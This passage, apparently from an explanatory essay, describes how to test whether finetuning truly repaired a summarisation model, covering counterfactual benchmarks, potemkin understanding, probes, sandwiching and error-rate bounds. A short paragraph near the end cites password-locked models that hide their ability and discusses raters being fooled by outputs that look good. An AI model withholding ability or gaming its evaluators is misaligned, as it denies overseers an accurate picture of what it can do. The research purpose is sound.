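Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Table Says Otherwise*, used a similar method on recent models. They took a database of football players, clubs and countries and made a second version with false facts, such as different capitals and birth dates. They kept linked facts consistent, so a country's code changed along with its name. They asked 214 matched questions about each version without telling the models which version they had. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to the easiest questions, which require looking up a single row, and to the hardest, which require combining tables and comparing dates or values.

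| Model | Easiest, real facts | Easiest, altered facts | Hardest, real facts | Hardest, altered facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 98 | 100 | 95 | 89 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 100 | 100 | 77 | 58 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98 | 97 | 66 | 55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 89 | 69 | 41 | 31 |

Three of the four models read a single altered fact almost perfectly but did worse with altered facts when the question took several steps. At the hardest level, which had only 74 questions, Gemini got four fewer right, which could be chance, but GPT-5.4-Mini got 14 fewer right. Wang and Liu read the explanations for the changed answers and found that the models had often justified those answers with real-world facts. They haven't yet tested the models without the tables, which would show what each model remembered. They also asked for direct answers with only a brief explanation, so step-by-step reasoning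 might have reduced the errors.

If developers test a summariser by changing only the sentence in a ruling that says "the appeal is dismissed", the summariser may copy the new sentence correctly and still fail on rulings where the outcome depends on combining passages many pages apart. Developers also need to edit the court's reasons, or the ruling will contradict itself and even a careful reader won't know which outcome to report.

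### Familiar tasks under altered rules

Developers can also keep the input the same and change the rules of the task. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) treat a task as a function $f_w(x)$, where x is the input and w is the set of conditions the task assumes. When the prompt replaces w with less usual conditions, a model that has learned the general procedure should still be able to do the task, while one that has learned only the usual version should do much worse, or keep giving the usual answers. For instance, 27 + 35 is 62 in base 10 but 63 in base 9, because columns carry at nine instead of ten.

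A model might fail because it doesn't understand the new rule, so the researchers added an easier question about the rule itself, such as which number comes next in base 9. The table shows the percentage of questions GPT-4 answered correctly when prompted to think step by step.

| Task | Usual rule | Altered rule | Understood the altered rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers, in base 10 or base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
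| Working out what a program does, counting positions from 0 or from 1 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Judging whether chess openings are legal, with the usual setup or with knights and bishops swapped | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100.0 |

Guessing would give 50 per cent on the chess task, so GPT-4 could hardly do it once the pieces had moved. But a low score under an altered rule doesn't always mean that the model lacks the ability. One worked example raised GPT-4's accuracy at addition in base 8 from 60.2 to 97.3 per cent, and 16 examples raised it in base 9 from 38.6 to 88.4 per cent. One example can hardly teach a model to add, so it probably brought out an ability the model already had. Wu and colleagues instead emphasise that a gap remained in most bases and that further examples helped less and less.

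They acknowledge that the method can exaggerate a fault if the altered task is harder for anyone, or hide one if the model practised the altered version in pretraining. GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11. Models that were better at the usual tasks also tended to be better at the altered ones, so the ordinary scores were still somewhat informative.

Researchers have also disagreed about what such tests show. Two critiques used puzzles with a rearranged alphabet to challenge the claim that language models can reason by analogy. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* with evidence that models can solve those puzzles too.

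In more recent results, models' performance depends heavily on the kind of alteration. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) distinguishes changing a condition and working forward from reasoning about what would have happened in a particular case. Suppose a program adds a secret number to its input. Working forward is like being told that the secret number is 7 and calculating the output for 9. In the second kind of question, the model knows only that an input of 5 gave 12, so it must infer the secret number before it can say what 9 would have given. Reasoning models such as o4-mini were nearly perfect at working forward through code but scored less than half on questions that needed the extra inference. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) reports that six frontier models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, remained far from perfect on open-ended questions about altered premises.

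A good summariser can fail questions like these, because reporting that a court dismissed an appeal doesn't require working out how the case would have gone if the claimant had filed on time. A fairer test of an altered rule would put a note at the top of the ruling saying that in this court, "sustained" means the appeal failed. A model that reads for the outcome should apply the note, while one that has learned to match familiar words will report the wrong winner. The developers should check separately that the model understood the note.

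### Explaining a concept and applying it

A teacher usually assumes that a student who can define a legal term correctly can also recognise an example of it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that this inference works for people because they misunderstand concepts in only a few typical ways. They define a keystone as a set of questions that a person would answer correctly only if they understood the concept. A model has "potemkin understanding" when it answers every keystone question correctly but gets some other questions about the concept wrong.

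The researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to use the concepts they had defined correctly. The models got 94.2 per cent of the definitions right. When they used those concepts, they misclassified a little over a quarter of the examples and failed about 40 per cent of the time when they had to write or edit an example. Guessing would misclassify half the examples; the paper doubles the classification error rate so that guessing scores 1, and therefore reports 0.55. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly but then wrote lines that didn't rhyme.

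In another test, each model wrote an example of a concept, or a deliberate non-example, and later judged its own work. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 per cent of the time, but o3-mini, a reasoning model, did so less than 2 per cent of the time. Self-contradiction may therefore be less common in newer models, most of which reason before they answer. But the reasoning models in the study did no better than the others on a third test, in which models graded their own answers to exam questions they had written. Mancoridis and colleagues treat every disagreement between an answer and its grade as a misunderstanding, although an ambiguous question or a slip could also cause a disagreement. They also use examples to argue that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make these mistakes, but they don't report how often people made them.

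The summariser's developers could ask it to explain "the appeal is dismissed", then say who won in each of twenty short rulings that use the phrase, and finally summarise those rulings. A repaired model should succeed at all three. If only the appearance has improved, the explanation may be excellent while the summaries name the wrong winner. Failing to explain the phrase is weaker evidence against a repair, because a model finetuned only to summarise might respond to any question with a summary.

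### Comparison with the base model and internal checks

Developers should also test the base model on the same documents, using the best prompt they can find. If finetuning repaired the model, the finetuned model should do at least as well without special prompting as the base model does with that prompt. If the base model does better on rulings, finetuning has hidden some of the model's ability to handle them.

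Comparing a finetuned model with the original can overturn the impression that training has helped. When Chen and colleagues finetuned their 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics questions with bare answers, its accuracy fell from 68.8 to 23.6 per cent. Even a copy finetuned on the test questions and answers reached only 64.2 per cent. Someone who compared only the two finetuned copies would have seen a large gap and missed that both were worse than the original.

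The comparison can also make finetuning look too good. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B answered 5.1 per cent of Wang and Liu's questions about real facts correctly, while the instruction-tuned version answered 68.2 per cent correctly. But they gave the base model an instruction with no examples, and base models often continue such a prompt instead of answering it. The questions about altered facts are more informative about what instruction tuning achieved, because remembering the real world couldn't help the model answer them. Accuracy on those rose from 0.9 to 43.5 per cent, about two-thirds of the gain on real facts.

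Developers can also take pairs of rulings that differ only in outcome and train a linear probe to read the outcome from the model's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the summary depends on it. Jain and colleagues' networks, for example, still held a count of the letter "a" after they had stopped outputting it. To test for dependence, developers can run the model on one ruling and replace the activity that represents the outcome with the matching activity from the other ruling in the pair. The summary should switch to the other outcome if the model uses this information, and stay the same if the model relies on the opening.

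This check can fail in both directions. The copied activity may contain information besides the outcome, or the model may store the outcome in several places, so that changing one has no effect. Developers should also keep the probe out of training, as Cotra advised for inspection tools in general.

### When the trainers cannot judge the output

All these tests need someone who knows the right answer. Raters without legal training may not know what a ruling decided, so they may reward the wrong summaries during finetuning. Cotra's 2021 proposal included a method for studying this problem, called sandwiching because the model's potential lies between the abilities of a less capable group of people and a more capable one.

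Ordinary readers would train the summariser on rulings without any help or data from lawyers. They could take more time, divide a ruling among several people, or use another AI system to find relevant passages. Lawyers would grade the summaries only after training had finished. If the method works, their grades should approach those they would give a model trained by lawyers. If it improves only the appearance of the summaries, the lawyers will give them poor grades even though the ordinary readers are pleased with them.

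Wentworth thought there was an 80 per cent chance that, without major conceptual progress, nobody would find a version that works across domains. Cotra replied that researchers had put little effort into the problem and didn't yet know whether it was easy or hard. Wentworth answered that people had faced very similar problems for centuries without finding a good solution, and gave his example of the business owner and the lawyer.

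Yudkowsky saw value in having a second group that is harder to fool, as long as researchers don't try too many times and the system isn't too capable. The number of tries matters because a useless method with a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck each time has a 64 per cent chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts. Another participant objected that two groups may disagree without either being wrong, especially about moral questions. People can also disagree this way about which points a summary should include, so the lawyers should mainly grade whether its statements are true.

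Two later experiments had a similar structure. Greenblatt and colleagues' password-locked models did not recover their full hidden ability when they were trained on a weaker model's answers. In Raghavendra and colleagues' mathematics experiment, GPT-4o served as the rater and the answer key served as the expert, and GPT-4o's ratings differed sharply from the answer-key scores on which model was better. Neither experiment gave the weaker supervisor the kind of help that sandwiching is meant to study.

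### A design for the news summariser

The developers could combine these tests as follows.

1. **Choose the domains.** Before finetuning, they set aside court rulings, medical trial reports without their abstracts, and transcripts of council meetings. Like news, all three require a reader to separate claims from established facts, keep track of who said what, and find the outcome. Unlike news, they usually give the outcome late. Where possible, the developers choose documents from after the end of the model's pretraining data. They also write down what will count as a pass.
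2. **Measure the base model.** They find a good prompt using separate documents, then record how often the base model gets the outcome wrong in each domain.
3. **Plant altered facts.** They choose 300 documents from each domain and make a second version of each with the opposite outcome. An appeal succeeds instead of failing, a drug works instead of making no difference, or a council rejects a plan it had approved. An expert checks that the rest of the document fits the new outcome. For some documents they also make a version that states the outcome in the opening paragraph, and another that changes only an irrelevant detail, such as a date.
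4. **Collect the summaries.** The finetuned model summarises every version, as does the base model with its prompt. A simple program that copies the opening provides a third set. The developers repeat the finetuning with several random seeds, since McCoy and colleagues' 100 copies of BERT differed widely on unfamiliar sentences.
5. **Score them blind.** The developers shuffle the summaries and remove anything that identifies the system or the version. A reader who sees only the summary writes down the outcome it reports, and another person compares this with the known answer. For 50 documents in each domain, a lawyer, doctor or council clerk also checks every statement in the summary against the source. Different readers rate the style.

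Planting the facts makes scoring faster because the developers already know the outcome of each version. Nobody has to spend two hours reading a sixty-page ruling to check whether the summary reports the outcome correctly.

The main result is the percentage of pairs in which the model reports both outcomes correctly. A model that ignores the outcome and always answers as if the claimant were right will get exactly one version of each pair right, so its accuracy will be 50 per cent, but it will get no complete pairs right. Random guessing would get 25 per cent of pairs right. A model that reads 95 per cent of the versions correctly, with independent errors, would get about 90 per cent of pairs right.

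| Measurement | If the model is repaired | If only the appearance has improved |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out news | High | High |
| Style ratings in the three domains | High | High |
| Outcome correct in unaltered documents | Close to the rate on news | Much lower, especially when the outcome comes late |
| Both outcomes correct in an altered pair | About 90 per cent | Between 0 and 25 per cent |
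| Outcome moved to the opening | Little change in accuracy | Large improvement |
| Irrelevant detail changed | Same outcome reported | Same outcome reported |
| Comparison with the well-prompted base model | At least as accurate | No more accurate, perhaps less |
| Internal activity for the outcome swapped | Summary reports the other outcome | Summary stays the same |

Both hypotheses predict the same result in three of the rows. The table includes the news score and the style ratings because developers often rely on them, and it includes the irrelevant change to detect a model that reacts to any edit.

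Real results will probably be mixed. The model might handle trials and council meetings but fail on rulings, perhaps because it doesn't know what "remitted" means. The developers could replace the legal terms with everyday words and test it again. If it then succeeds, it can find an outcome but lacks some vocabulary, and training on legal examples should help. If it still fails when the outcome comes late but succeeds when it comes early, it probably relies on the opening.

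### How many clean summaries are enough

Even a perfect score leaves room for rare errors. If a summariser makes a serious error at a rate p, and errors in different summaries are unrelated, the chance of seeing none in n summaries is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

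If nobody finds an error in 300 summaries, the developers can be 95 per cent confident only that the error rate is below about 1 per cent. A single error in 300 would raise that limit to about 1.6 per cent. They would need about 3,000 error-free summaries to show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1 per cent.

The limit applies to the kind of document the developers sampled. If they find no errors in 100 summaries from each of three domains, they can exclude an average error rate above 1 per cent across the mixture, but only rates above 3 per cent for rulings alone. In this design, the expert checks every statement in only 50 summaries per domain. For errors other than the wrong outcome, finding none in those 50 therefore excludes only rates above about 6 per cent in that domain.

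The calculation also assumes that the checkers find every error. If they find only 80 per cent of them, 300 summaries with no reported errors rule out only error rates above 1.25 per cent. Ten summaries of the same ruling also don't count as ten separate trials, because a confusing passage may cause the same error in all of them.

### The objection that every model fails somewhere

One failure on an unfamiliar document does not prove that a model has improved only in appearance. People make mistakes too, and with enough effort somebody can find a document that any given model will summarise badly, so no model would ever count as repaired if a single failure could rule it out.

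A failure is therefore informative only if understanding the document requires the skill that finetuning was meant to supply. A court ruling is suitable because its reader has to separate allegations from findings, as a reader of news does, but not if it is in a language the model has barely seen, since the model may then fail because it doesn't understand the words. Competent people should also succeed on the test items, and Gardner and colleagues checked this for theirs.

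The developers also need to know how the base model did on the same documents, because the same failure can have different causes. Suppose the finetuned model reports the wrong outcome in 30 per cent of rulings. If the base model, well prompted, was wrong in 5 per cent, finetuning has probably given the model a habit that hides an ability it still has. If the base model was also wrong in 30 per cent, finetuning has improved the model's writing but not its reading. If the base model was wrong in 60 per cent under every prompt anyone tried, finetuning has partly repaired the model's ability to report outcomes, though the summariser still isn't safe to use on rulings.
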